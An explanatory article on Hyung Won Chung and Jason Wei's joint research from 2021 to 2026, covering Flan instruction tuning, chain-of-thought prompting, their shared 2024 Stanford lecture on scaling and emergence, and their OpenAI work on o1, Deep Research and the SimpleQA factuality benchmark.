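# Hyung Won Chung and Jason Wei: joint research, lectures and career moves, 2021 to 2026

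## 2021 to early 2023: instruction tuning and chain of thought at Google Brain

Hyung Won Chung and Jason Wei are AI researchers who worked together at Google Brain, then OpenAI, then Meta, until Wei announced in November 2026 that he was joining the data company Mercor. Their joint papers at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, date mostly from 2022. Most are about improving the performance of existing language models, especially by training them to follow instructions and having them write out their reasoning before they answer.

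Chung is from South Korea and earned a doctorate at MIT before joining Google Brain. He described his job there as working on whatever was holding up the training of larger models. Sometimes that meant writing software or running the training itself, and later it meant instruction tuning and reasoning.

Wei writes in his blog post *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that he started in medical imaging and gave it up when the work gained little traction. According to *Jason Wei CV*, he joined Google Brain as an AI Resident in October 2020. He became a research engineer in December 2021, a research scientist in June 2022 and a senior research scientist in October 2022.

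### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it does this on a broad body of text. In a post called "Six intuitions about large language models", Wei gives examples of what a network must learn to do this. Continuing "The capital of Denmark is" with "Copenhagen" rather than "London" requires knowing a fact about the world, and continuing a first-grade arithmetic exam requires being able to add.

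A language model that has only been pretrained to predict text does not always do what a user asks. Wei and Tay (2022) point out in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* that such a model sometimes repeats the question or ignores the instruction. The remedy is finetuning, which means training the pretrained model further on a much smaller body of data. Engineers had long finetuned a model for a single task, such as translation. Instruction tuning finetunes a model on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction, so that it also follows instructions that were not in its training data. In *The Flan Collection*, Google's announcement of its public instruction-tuning data, Longpre and Roberts (2023) attribute most of language models' ability to handle new tasks to this training.

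Researchers measure such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark is "held out" if the model was not finetuned on its tasks. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the question, while a few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples before the question.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Wei says it helps because some pieces of text take far more work to compute than others. His example is the question "What is the square of ((8-2)*3+4)^3/8?" with three possible answers. A model that has to begin with the letter of the right answer must do all the arithmetic before writing anything, but it can do a little at a time if it writes down each intermediate result first.

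The models in the Google papers described here learned by imitating the answers in their training data. They were not trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries outputs and is adjusted to produce more of the kind that earn a reward. RL became central to Chung and Wei's work only later, with OpenAI's o1.

### What each did without the other

Wei's two best-known ideas came before his collaboration with Chung. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), which Chung did not co-author, introduced instruction tuning under the name FLAN. The researchers rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions in ordinary language, then used them to finetune a model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The finetuned model did substantially better than the same model without instruction tuning on types of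 task that the finetuning had not included.

Wei and eight colleagues, not including Chung, released "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" in January 2022. Their method needs no additional training. The user puts a worked example in the prompt, with the reasoning written out, and the model follows the same form when it answers the next question. Wei notes that large models do much better this way than when they answer directly, but small models do worse because their reasoning becomes incoherent. In the model family Wei lists for the method, the benefit began at 68 billion parameters.

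Chung's separate work dealt more with how large models are trained. He was one of five lead authors of T5X, a Google system for training them. He also helped to train PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter model that Google presented in 2022 and that most of the joint work then drew on. Wei is also among PaLM's 67 authors, but Chung names training PaLM as part of his job at Google, whereas Wei sums up his own years there by chain-of-thought prompting, instruction tuning and emergent abilities, which appear only in larger models.

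### "Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models"

A paper of October 2022, with about 35 authors, combined instruction tuning and chain of thought. Chung, Le Hou and Shayne Longpre are listed first and Wei last. Yi Tay, a Google colleague who worked on several of these papers, thanks Longpre, Wei, Chung and Hou as "co-leads on Flan" in *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*.

The team began by merging the 2021 FLAN data with two large public collections, P3 and Super-Natural Instructions, and adding datasets for dialog, program writing and step-by-step reasoning. The combined collection had 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. To turn a dataset into instructions, the researchers wrote templates, which are fixed wordings with gaps where a program inserts each question and its answer. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up whose 11 authors include Chung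 and Wei, describes how the templates differ in wording, in whether the instruction comes before or after the solved examples, in how they separate those examples, and in whether a multiple-choice question lists its options.

Every task could thus appear with or without solved examples, and some could appear with or without a chain of thought. Wei's arithmetic question would look roughly like this in the two answer formats (the wording here is only illustrative):

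| Format | Text given to the model | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answer the question. What is the square of ((8-2)*3+4)^3/8? | 1,771,561 |
| Chain of thought | Answer the question, reasoning step by step. What is the square of ((8-2)*3+4)^3/8? | 8-2 is 6, and 6*3+4 is 22. The cube of 22 is 10,648, and an eighth of that is 1,331. The square of 1,331 is 1,771,561. |

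The experiments varied the number of finetuning tasks, the size of the model and whether the data included chain-of-thought examples. The team trained Flan-PaLM from versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They also trained the smaller T5 models and released them publicly as Flan-T5. According to Wei and Tay, the team tested the models on four groups of held-out tasks: MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects; BIG-Bench Hard and MGSM, two reasoning benchmarks that Chung and Wei had helped to make; and TyDiQA, which tests question answering in several languages. The average score over the four rose with the size of the model and the number of finetuning tasks.

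Finetuning the largest PaLM on all the tasks took 0.2% of the computation used to pretrain it. The practical case for the method is that a company that has already paid to train a large model can improve it at little extra cost.

Chung and Wei also co-wrote *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022), the paper on UL2R, a method that needs little computation and can be combined with Flan. UL2R continues pretraining for a few more steps on the same data, but also trains the model to restore passages that have been removed or garbled. Applied to an unfinished version of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, it matched the finished PaLM with half the computation, or 4.4 million fewer hours on Google's chips. Wei and Tay reported that PaLM trained with both UL2R and Flan beat plain PaLM by 10% across the four test groups, and it also beat the versions with only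 one of the two methods. The combined model scored 75.4% on MMLU, then a record, when it wrote several chains of thought for each question and gave the most common answer.

Wei ranked this work above the first FLAN paper, which he described as "basically like a trial run" for it in his post "Research I enjoy". He also predicted there that instruction tuning would last because it would improve with more data and better pretrained models.

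### Which ingredients mattered

PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, is too expensive to retrain for each test of what happens when an element is removed. Longpre and colleagues ran these tests on a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. They finetuned it on the full 2022 recipe, then repeated the training with one element missing. Each cell in the table gives the zero-shot score and then the few-shot score, in percent.

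| Training recipe | Reasoning tests | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard, with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 35.8 / 34.1 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 33.9 / 35.2 |
| No chain-of-thought data | 28.8 / 24.6 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 12.0 |
| No inverted tasks | 32.2 / 23.5 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 15.7 / 13.0 |
| No balancing of sources | 32.3 / 30.5 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 13.8 / 15.4 |
| No few-shot templates | 38.9 / 28.6 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 18.6 / 23.3 |

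Without chain-of-thought data, the model lost much of its ability to reason in writing, even when trained on well over a thousand other tasks. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard with solved examples fell by about two thirds. Training on short answers evidently did not carry over to long ones. Little reasoning data was needed, since the three main sources made up 46%, 28% and 25% of the training mixture and left only about 1% for everything else, including the chain-of-thought data.

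Inverting a task means giving the model the answer and training it to write the question. This did not improve scores on tasks like those in training, but it greatly improved them on held-out tasks. Balancing how often each source appears helped on every measure. Mixing zero-shot and few-shot prompts also helped, although Longpre and colleagues had expected that a small model would have to trade one skill for the other. Adding as little as 5% few-shot templates raised zero-shot scores markedly. Their summary that mixing helped in all settings is slightly too strong, because the model without few-shot templates did better on the zero-shot reasoning tests, scoring 38.9 against 35.8.

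Of the 1,836 tasks that Longpre and colleagues collected, 1,556 came from a single source, Super-Natural Instructions. In tests on T5 models of five sizes, scores on held-out tasks rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of tasks doubled, except in the smallest model, which peaked early. But variety mattered more than the number of tasks. Leaving Super-Natural Instructions out of an equally weighted mixture lowered the MMLU score only from 47.3 to 46.8, while leaving out P3, which contributed far fewer tasks, lowered it to 44.7. Longpre and colleagues warn against expecting much from adding more tasks without attention to their diversity and quality.

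The same 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 50.3% on zero-shot MMLU when finetuned on Flan 2022, compared with at most 46.1% when finetuned on older public collections. The Flan 2022 version also slightly outscored OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model 58 times its size, which scored 49.1%. The comparison with OPT-IML-Max is weaker evidence for the recipe because the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, while the T5 models differ only in finetuning.

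Flan-T5 was also a good starting point for people who needed a model for a single task. When finetuned further on that task, it learned faster than plain T5 and reached a higher score. On tasks with little training data, Flan-T5 sometimes scored higher than finetuned T5 even without further finetuning.

### Two reasoning benchmarks

Chain-of-thought prompting had become known for its results on school arithmetic in English, and two joint papers in 2022 applied it more widely. Mirac Suzgun, a Stanford doctoral student and Wei's intern that year, was first author on "Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them." BIG-Bench was a very large collection of tasks, which Wei liked but found a great pain to run. The paper picked out 23 tasks on which PaLM scored below human raters, and this smaller set became BIG-Bench Hard. If a model did well on these tasks once it wrote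 out its reasoning, its earlier failures were partly due to how researchers had prompted it.

For small models, the effect of chain of thought depended on whether the prompt included solved examples. On BIG-Bench Hard, it raised the score of Longpre and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 from 26.2% to 33.9% without solved examples, but lowered it from 39.3% to 35.2% with them. These results only partly fit Wei's remark that small models confuse themselves, since the model improved when it had no solved examples.

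"Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners", with Freda Shi and Suzgun as lead authors, tested chain-of-thought reasoning across languages. Its benchmark, MGSM, consists of multi-step grade-school math problems in multiple languages, including some that are rare in training text. Success on it therefore takes more than memorizing the forms of English school exercises. Wei includes this multilingual reasoning in a list of abilities that appear with model size. He puts its threshold at the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, as the 8-billion-parameter version was too small.

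Both benchmarks stayed in use longer than the models they were made for. In "Successful language model evals", Wei names OpenAI, Anthropic (for Claude) and Google (for Gemini) among the users of MGSM, and Anthropic, Google and Meta (for Llama) among those of BIG-Bench Hard. He calls the two benchmarks "decent but not among the best". Some BIG-Bench Hard tasks, he argues, such as recommending movies or closing parentheses, were difficult and correlated with model size, but a high score on them was little evidence of intelligence. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, as a record of what models could do in 2022 and early 2023.

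Instruction tuning remained in use, but in a smaller role than those papers gave it. Longpre and colleagues already expected other methods, such as training on human ratings of a model's answers, to build on it. By the time Wei wrote "Life lessons from reinforcement learning", he saw imitating human-written solutions as a way to get a model started, after which it should learn from its own attempts.

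### The working relationship and the move to OpenAI

Chung and Wei also co-authored *UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the training objective used in UL2R; a study known as Flan-MoE, which applied instruction tuning to models that use only part of their network for each input; and "Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge", published in *Nature* in 2023.

With author lists this long, a shared byline is weak evidence that two people worked closely together, but Wei's personal writing offers better evidence. In "Practicing AI research", a post about his approach to research, he thanked Chung and two others for comments. He also recommended going out of one's way to work with particular people, which he named as one of the habits that had served him best. *Thoughts*, his list of short notes, includes one from 2023 titled "Hyung Won", the only entry whose title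 is just a colleague's name. Two notes from 2024 are titled "History of Flan-2" and "People who influenced me".

Google announced the public release of the Flan Collection on February 1, 2023. Wei left for OpenAI the same month. Chung also joined OpenAI that year, and The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025) describes the two as having moved as a pair.

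## 2024: the shared Stanford lecture and the case for scale

By spring 2024 Chung and Wei both worked at OpenAI, and on April 11 they shared a session of CS25, Stanford's seminar course on Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Stanford (2024) scheduled Wei's "Intuitions on Language Models" and Chung's "Shaping the Future of AI from the History of Transformer". Each talk was meant to last about 30 minutes, with questions to both men at the end. But Wei finished after 26 minutes and took his questions before Chung began, and the closing questions all went to Chung.

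Wei and Chung both argued for scaling in their shared Stanford CS25 lecture, but in very different ways. Scaling means improving models by using more computation, data and parameters.

### Wei: one objective, millions of tasks

Wei recommended reading data by hand. He told the class that in 2019, when he was building a program to classify types of lung cancer, he wanted to learn the task himself first. His adviser said learning it would take a medical degree and three years of pathology. Wei went ahead anyway, reading the papers and asking pathologists what he had got wrong. The intuitions he gained led to many papers.

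He approached language models in the same way, by looking at the sentences they learn from. Given "Dartmouth students like to", a model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.6 to "drink" and 0.3 to "study". If the next word in the text is "drink", training adjusts the model to bring the 0.6 closer to 1. The loss, which measures how far off the model was, is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct word. A probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and 0.3 gives 1.20.

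Different sentences exercise different skills, and Wei therefore described next-word prediction as "massively multi-task learning". Some of his examples, slightly shortened, were:

| Skill | Text so far | Should be likely | Should be unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | In my free time, I like to | code | banana |
| Word meaning | I bought papaya, dragon fruit, and | durian | squirrel |
| Judging sentiment | I was on the edge of my seat. The movie was | good | bad |
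| Spatial reasoning | Zuko stood next to Iroh in the kitchen. Zuko left the | kitchen | store |

Most real text doesn't divide so neatly into tasks. Wei's example was a Wikipedia sentence that begins "Biden married Neilia Hunter, a student". Predicting "Hunter" takes world knowledge, and the next token is a comma, but he could not name a task that includes predicting "student".

Averaged over all this text, the loss falls predictably as computation grows. Wei cited a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues in which the trend held over seven orders of magnitude. He said that nobody has a good explanation and offered two "hand-wavy" ones. The first is that a large model has room for rare facts that a small one has to leave out. The second is that simple patterns such as grammar use up a small model's capacity, while a large one can also carry out the more complicated steps that a math problem needs.

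### How a smooth total can hide a sudden gain

Wei then described the total loss as a weighted sum of the losses on all the separate tasks, which need not fall at the same rate. The figures below are an invented example with three tasks. Each total is 0.5 times the grammar loss, plus 0.4 times the knowledge loss, plus 0.1 times the math loss.

| Computation | Grammar | World knowledge | Math | Total loss |
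|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 4.75 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 10× | 2.40 | 4.50 | 6.00 | 3.60 |
| 100× | 2.00 | 4.10 | 6.00 | 3.24 |
| 1,000× | 2.00 | 4.05 | 3.00 | 2.92 |

The total falls by about 10% at every step. The math loss stays flat for two steps and then halves, just as grammar stops improving. The totals don't show this change, and someone who saw only the first three math results might conclude that scaling does nothing for math.

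With more tasks, a change in one of them is even harder to see in the total. In *Intuitions on language models*, the slides for another version of the talk, Wei gives math a weight of one ten-thousandth in a formula that adds up accuracies instead of losses. If the math loss had that weight, a drop of 3 would lower the total loss by 0.0003.

This arithmetic shows only that sudden gains are possible. Wei's evidence that they happen came from 202 BIG-Bench tasks, sorted by how accuracy changed with scale. Accuracy rose smoothly on 29% of them. On 33% it stayed at the level of guessing up to some model size and then climbed, which Wei calls an emergent ability. It stayed flat on 22%, showed no relation to scale on 13%, and fell as models grew on about 2.5%. A student asked whether there had been any sign in the loss before the climbs. Wei said he had not noticed any, but that he lacked results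 for many intermediate model sizes.

Some curves fall and then rise again. Wei's example was a prompt that asks the model to repeat "all that glisters is not glib" and leaves it to supply the last word. He explained the curve by splitting the task into three hidden ones:

| | Extra-small model | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can repeat text | yes | yes | yes |
| Can complete the proverb | no | yes | yes |
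| Can follow the instruction | no | no | yes |
| Answer | glib (right) | gold (wrong) | glib (right) |

The small model fails because it has picked up the proverb but not yet the ability to set it aside when told to.

### Is the suddenness an artifact of the metric?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which Chung did not co-author, Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), where they attributed many of the jumps in ability to the way researchers score the answers.

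Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a grader gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability p¹⁰. If p rises evenly with scale, from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of solved problems goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. The plot looks nearly flat and then rises sharply, even though the underlying skill improved at a constant rate. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous measures, found mostly smooth curves, and allowed that some genuine jumps might exist.

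This objection applies to one step in Wei's lecture. His formula describes loss, which is continuous, but his BIG-Bench percentages are based on accuracy. Loss may have been falling steadily all along on many of the 33% of tasks labeled "emergent".

When someone at CS25 asked about the paper, Wei said he always got that question, told the audience to read it and decide, and added that "the language model abilities are real". That does not answer the objection, since Schaeffer and colleagues disputed how abruptly and unpredictably the abilities arrive, not whether large models have them. Wei had answered it much better in a 2023 blog post, "Common arguments regarding emergent abilities". There he accepts that progress on some tasks looks smooth under another metric, but argues that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591,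 any partial credit for it would be arbitrary.

He also writes that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict a larger model's exact-match score, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. In the 2022 paper, the loss had improved even in small models that scored no better than chance, but he and his co-authors could not use it to forecast the later rise in scores. Changing the metric also did not smooth every curve, since the loss on transliteration into the phonetic alphabet had a large kink.

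Wei's best evidence is probably the curves in which performance falls and then rises as models get larger. All-or-nothing scoring can make a steady improvement look abrupt, but it cannot make the improvement look like a decline. These curves therefore show that models of different sizes handle a task differently, though the rise could still be gradual.

Later work supports each side in part. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a finding by Du and colleagues that abilities appear once pretraining loss falls to a certain threshold, and that this threshold remains under continuous metrics. Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by loss instead of model size. By that definition, math in the invented table above would emerge at a total loss between 3.24 and 2.92, whatever the model's size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* found abrupt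 changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. This shows that real reorganizations occur, but because the models were small, it does not show that they explain the BIG-Bench results.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another argument against emergence: larger models may simply improve predictably at using examples in the prompt and, after instruction tuning, at following instructions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that mixing easy and hard questions in one score can create an apparent threshold. It recommends that anyone claiming emergence use a continuous score, separate questions by difficulty, vary the prompts, and look for measures inside the model that change before the jump. Wei's 33% figure has not passed those checks. His claim that large models can do things small ones cannot is secure, but how unpredictable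 the timing is depends on the task.

### Chung: cheaper computation as the driving force

Chung began with the common complaint that AI moves too fast to keep up with. He suggested studying the change itself by finding the dominant force behind it, understanding that force, and projecting it forward. To illustrate, he dropped a pen. Air resistance is hard to model, but the pen is heavy enough that gravity alone gives a good prediction of how far it falls, ½gt² after t seconds. Most of the future is unpredictable because too many forces interact, but Chung thinks AI research is closer to the pen because one force dominates it.

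That force is the falling cost of computation. Chung showed a chart from the computer scientist Rich Sutton covering more than 100 years, and said that the same money buys ten times as much computation every five years. That is about 58% more each year. He concluded that researchers should use this trend rather than compete with it.

In this he followed Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which he called perhaps the most important piece of writing in AI. Sutton argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and that researchers who try to copy their own idea of human thinking into machines fail in the end. Wei had also taken up the essay in a 2022 note listed in *Thoughts*, "What work withstands the bitter lesson".

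Chung put the lesson in terms of structure, meaning the assumptions about a problem that researchers build into a model. He drew a graph of performance against computation for several methods. In it, the method with the most structure does best when computation is scarce, then levels off. A method with less structure starts badly but later overtakes it, and one with still less needs even more computation before it works at all. Chung said some amount of structure is best at any given level of computation, data and algorithms, so he did not recommend removing it all at once. But he considered it a shortcut that researchers need to remove as those three improve. He said they seldom do, because they can publish a clever new component but get little credit for taking one out.

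Chung goes further than Sutton in one respect. Sutton wrote in his essay that modern vision networks discarded hand-designed features but kept convolution and certain invariances, such as recognizing an object wherever it appears in the image. When a student asked about these invariances, Chung said they reflect how people think they see and may now be keeping models from learning something more general.

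Another student objected that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, is ending. Chung called this a red herring because what matters is the available computation, which could keep growing through graphics chips, lower-precision arithmetic and chips built for one architecture. The student answered that such improvements are not the same as exponential growth. Chung replied, half joking by his own account, that people need only keep going until machines are better at designing chips. The student's objection was fair, since Chung's forecast depends on the trend continuing, and he gave a long record and some ideas for extending it but no mechanism that guarantees it. He also named energy as a possible limit.

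### What Chung would take out of the Transformer

A Transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called a vector. Attention lets the vectors exchange information, with more passing between those that match well. The original 2017 Transformer is an encoder-decoder. When it translates "That is good" into German, one stack of layers, the encoder, processes the English, and a second stack, the decoder, generates "Das ist gut" using the encoder's output. A decoder-only model, such as GPT-3, joins the English and the German into one sequence and processes it with a single stack.

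Chung briefly discussed a third design, the encoder-only model, which Google's BERT made popular in 2018. It turns a text into a single vector and then into a label such as "positive". The benchmarks of the time became much easier when models didn't have to generate text, and for a while an improvement of half a percentage point was enough for a paper. Chung thought this shortcut was of little use in the long term.

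He then changed an encoder-decoder step by step until it was almost a decoder-only model. This took four changes:

| Feature | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only | Assumption behind the extra structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link from output to input | Separate cross-attention | The same attention as everywhere else | Linking the two texts needs its own mechanism |
| Parameters | One set for input, one for output | One shared set | Input and output are very different |
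| What the output draws on | The encoder's last layer | The same layer of the input | Every stage needs the finished encoding |
| Attention within the input | In both directions | Backward only | Early words need information from later ones |

Chung's only comment on cross-attention was that it has the same number and shape of parameters as ordinary attention, so the two can share parameters.

He spent longer on the separate parameters for input and output. They suit a model that only translates, since one set can specialize in English and the other in German. A general model should combine its knowledge from both languages. In a chat, the reply in one turn also becomes part of the input to the next, so using different parameters for input and output makes little sense.

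Chung's evidence came from the Flan work with Wei. The team devoted 99% of its time to the decoder-only PaLM and three days to T5, an encoder-decoder, yet instruction tuning improved T5 much more. Chung hypothesized that academic datasets pair long inputs with short answers, because long answers are hard to grade, and that this happens to suit an encoder-decoder, which treats inputs and answers differently. People now mostly want long answers. His explanation is plausible but untested, and differences in size and pretraining between T5 and PaLM could also explain the result.

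In an encoder-decoder, even the decoder's first layer uses the output of the encoder's last layer. Layers at different depths hold different kinds of information. In image models, for example, low layers detect edges and high layers detect something like a cat's face. Chung had seen no harm from this mismatch in T5, whose encoder has up to 24 layers, but he was uneasy about models with ten or a thousand times as many.

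Attention in both directions improved BERT's score on the question-answering test SQuAD by perhaps 20 points, as he recalled. In the Flan experiments it hardly mattered, which he called "highly anecdotal" evidence that scale had solved the problem. It also requires more computation in conversation. If early words can draw on later ones, every new message changes their vectors, and the model has to process the whole conversation again. With backward-only attention, the model can store and reuse its earlier results. For ten messages of 100 words each, it then processes 1,000 words instead of 5,500 (100 + 200 + … + 1,000).

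A student asked whether sharing parameters was itself a restriction, and so added structure. Chung conceded that the matter is "somewhat subjective", but thought that treating input and output as different was a stronger assumption than treating both as sequences. A weakness of his argument is that it offers no way to measure structure, so a critic could call either design the less structured one. It is also easy, in hindsight, to describe whatever scaled well as less structured.

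Chung also did not think architecture was holding models back in 2024. He had worked on a paper that tried about 60 modifications of the Transformer and found that hardly any made much difference. He most wanted to drop an assumption in the training objective, next-word prediction, which treats the text that actually follows as the only right answer. That is reasonable for an arithmetic problem but not for a request to write a poem. He was therefore interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns from people's ratings to score answers, and its scores replace the single right answer. He doubted that this particular method would scale far, but he liked the principle of learning the objective too.

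### The objection that scale runs on human text

The most serious challenge to using the bitter lesson this way is that language models may not be an example of it. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, points out that Sutton's essay starts from chess and Go, where a program can produce unlimited data by playing, whereas people have to write text. On this view, scaling has made AI more dependent on human knowledge, which now enters through training data instead of rules. Sutton himself sounded unsure in a podcast interview that Rogers quotes. He said language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he wondered whether systems that learn from experience would replace them.

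Rogers also notes that developers now choose training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, and likens this to the old practice of writing patterns by hand. The Flan work partly supports this, since a model finetuned without chain-of-thought examples performed much worse at written reasoning.

A partial reply is that neither man claimed computation was enough. In Chung's summary of AI's history, researchers add "more data and compute", and Wei defined compute for the class as the amount of data times the size of the model. Chung was criticizing assumptions in the design of models, and Rogers's argument does not refute that criticism. But it does undermine his forecast, because cheaper computation alone will not keep the trend going if good human text runs short.

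A better reply is that models can need less human text if they learn from their own attempts, as Wei later recommended in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*. A model can try a math problem with a known answer any number of times, and a program can grade every attempt, much as in chess. Rogers has doubts about this too. Training a customer-service chatbot on real customers would expose them to its mistakes, and Rogers cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining does. The reply works for mathematics and programming, but it is much weaker where a good answer depends on what people know or want, because only people can supply the standard for those answers.

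### Where the two talks agree and differ

Chung and Wei both thought that developers should not specify a model's abilities one at a time. Wei said that a model learns to translate because some of its training text contains translations. Chung treated a translation as one more sequence, which a model can handle without components built for translation.

Wei started from sentences and test results and asked what a model would need in order to get them right, while Chung started from design decisions made in 2017 and 2018 and asked whether the reasons for them still held. This also led them to stress different things about prediction. Wei said that the total loss is predictable but individual abilities often are not. Chung was confident about the direction of the whole field and said little about which abilities would come next.

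Wei advised plotting scaling curves. He suggested that a researcher who has finetuned a model repeat the training with half the data. If the score is the same, collecting more data will probably not help. Chung told the students to look for assumptions in their own problems that more computation had made unnecessary. Wei's test is one way to find them, since by Chung's account a method has too much structure when its scaling curve has gone flat.

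## 2024 to mid-2025: reasoning models, factuality tests and safety training at OpenAI

On September 12, 2024, five months after the Stanford session, OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. Developers use RL to train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Chung had told the students he wanted a training objective that did not treat a single text as the only right answer. RL provides such an objective because any attempt that earns the reward counts as a success.

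### From prompted to trained reasoning

A model trained only to predict text will reason the way people do when they write for others. Wei pointed out in *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, a set of lecture slides from his time at OpenAI, that most reasoning on the internet is unlike the inner "stream of thought" developers want, in which someone tries an approach, sees that it is wrong and tries another. Giambattista Parascandolo, who also worked on o1, made the same point in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a talk with El-Kishky and Ren. People rarely write down their inner monologue, so a model has little of it to imitate.

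In 2021 Parascandolo had found that GPT-3 did better on simple word problems when he told it to think first, but the trick was unreliable, and the model couldn't keep it up for long. RL instead strengthens whatever reasoning earns a reward, whether or not a person would have written it. Ahmed El-Kishky said in the same talk that o1's chains of thought were longer and better than prompted ones, and that the model had begun to correct its own errors, switch strategies and split hard problems into parts. In one example, it tried to decode a message using anagrams and simple letter substitutions before it found that each pair of letters stood for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. For instance, "oy" stands for "t", the 20th letter, because o is the 15th and y is the 25th.

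Imitation probably still played a part in this. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* says OpenAI also created a lot of training data with longer and more sophisticated reasoning, but calls the new training process the real breakthrough. OpenAI described that process only in outline.

The gains were largest where answers are easy to check. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported results on the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when it gave the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Accuracy rose with more RL and with more time to reason, but OpenAI plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along that axis multiplies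 the amount of computation.

Wei called this a second paradigm of scaling, after next-word prediction. He also thought chains of thought helped because many problems, such as sudoku, are easier to check than to solve. He later developed this idea into his "verifier's rule". The improvement did not extend to some writing tasks, where raters who did not know which model wrote each answer did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

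### What the credits establish

In his slides, Wei described o1 as the work of most of the company. In its credits, OpenAI lists him and Chung among 21 "Foundational Contributors" to the reasoning research, who are named in alphabetical order, but does not specify what either man did. It lists seven other people as leaders of the research.

Deep Research, which OpenAI released in February 2025, applied the same RL methods to browsing. It spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web to answer a user's question, then writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) lists Isa Fulford and Zhiqing Sun as research leads and Chung and Wei among nine foundational contributors. It also lists Chung as a core research contributor. Chung writes on his website that he then moved to coding agents and led the training of Codex mini. He does not describe sharing that role with Wei.

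Deep Research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for o1. Deep Research's access to a browser and Python may explain part of that gap. OpenAI also warned that Deep Research often failed to convey how uncertain its answers were, the problem Chung and Wei had tried to measure a few months earlier.

### SimpleQA: does a model know what it knows?

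Better models also made testing harder. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes Wei as saying that strong exam results don't necessarily translate into something a user can feel. Even with his scientific background, Wei found it hard to think of prompts where GPT-4o failed, o1 did well and he could grade the answer. "We all need to find harder prompts," he wrote. Both benchmarks he then built with Chung avoid the difficult part, grading, by using questions with short answers.

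*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei and Karina Nguyen share first authorship, and Chung is third of eight authors.

The team hired people to write questions with one indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was not precise enough, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. Each writer had to cite a web page as evidence and look at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of the four was wrong, the writer had to write another question.

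A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. The team kept a question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. As a check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and 56 answers did not match the agreed answer. The automatic grader had misjudged 15 of them and the third person had made 13 mistakes, which left 28 faulty questions. Wei and colleagues therefore put the error rate at about 3%.

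ChatGPT grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is the footballer Wout Weghorst, "I don't know" counts as not attempted. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" counts as incorrect because it includes a false claim, even though the claim is hedged. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

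The main score, the F-score, combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted, it equals 2c / (2c + 2i + n). Wei and colleagues also suggest a score in which a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points, and an abstention counts as zero.

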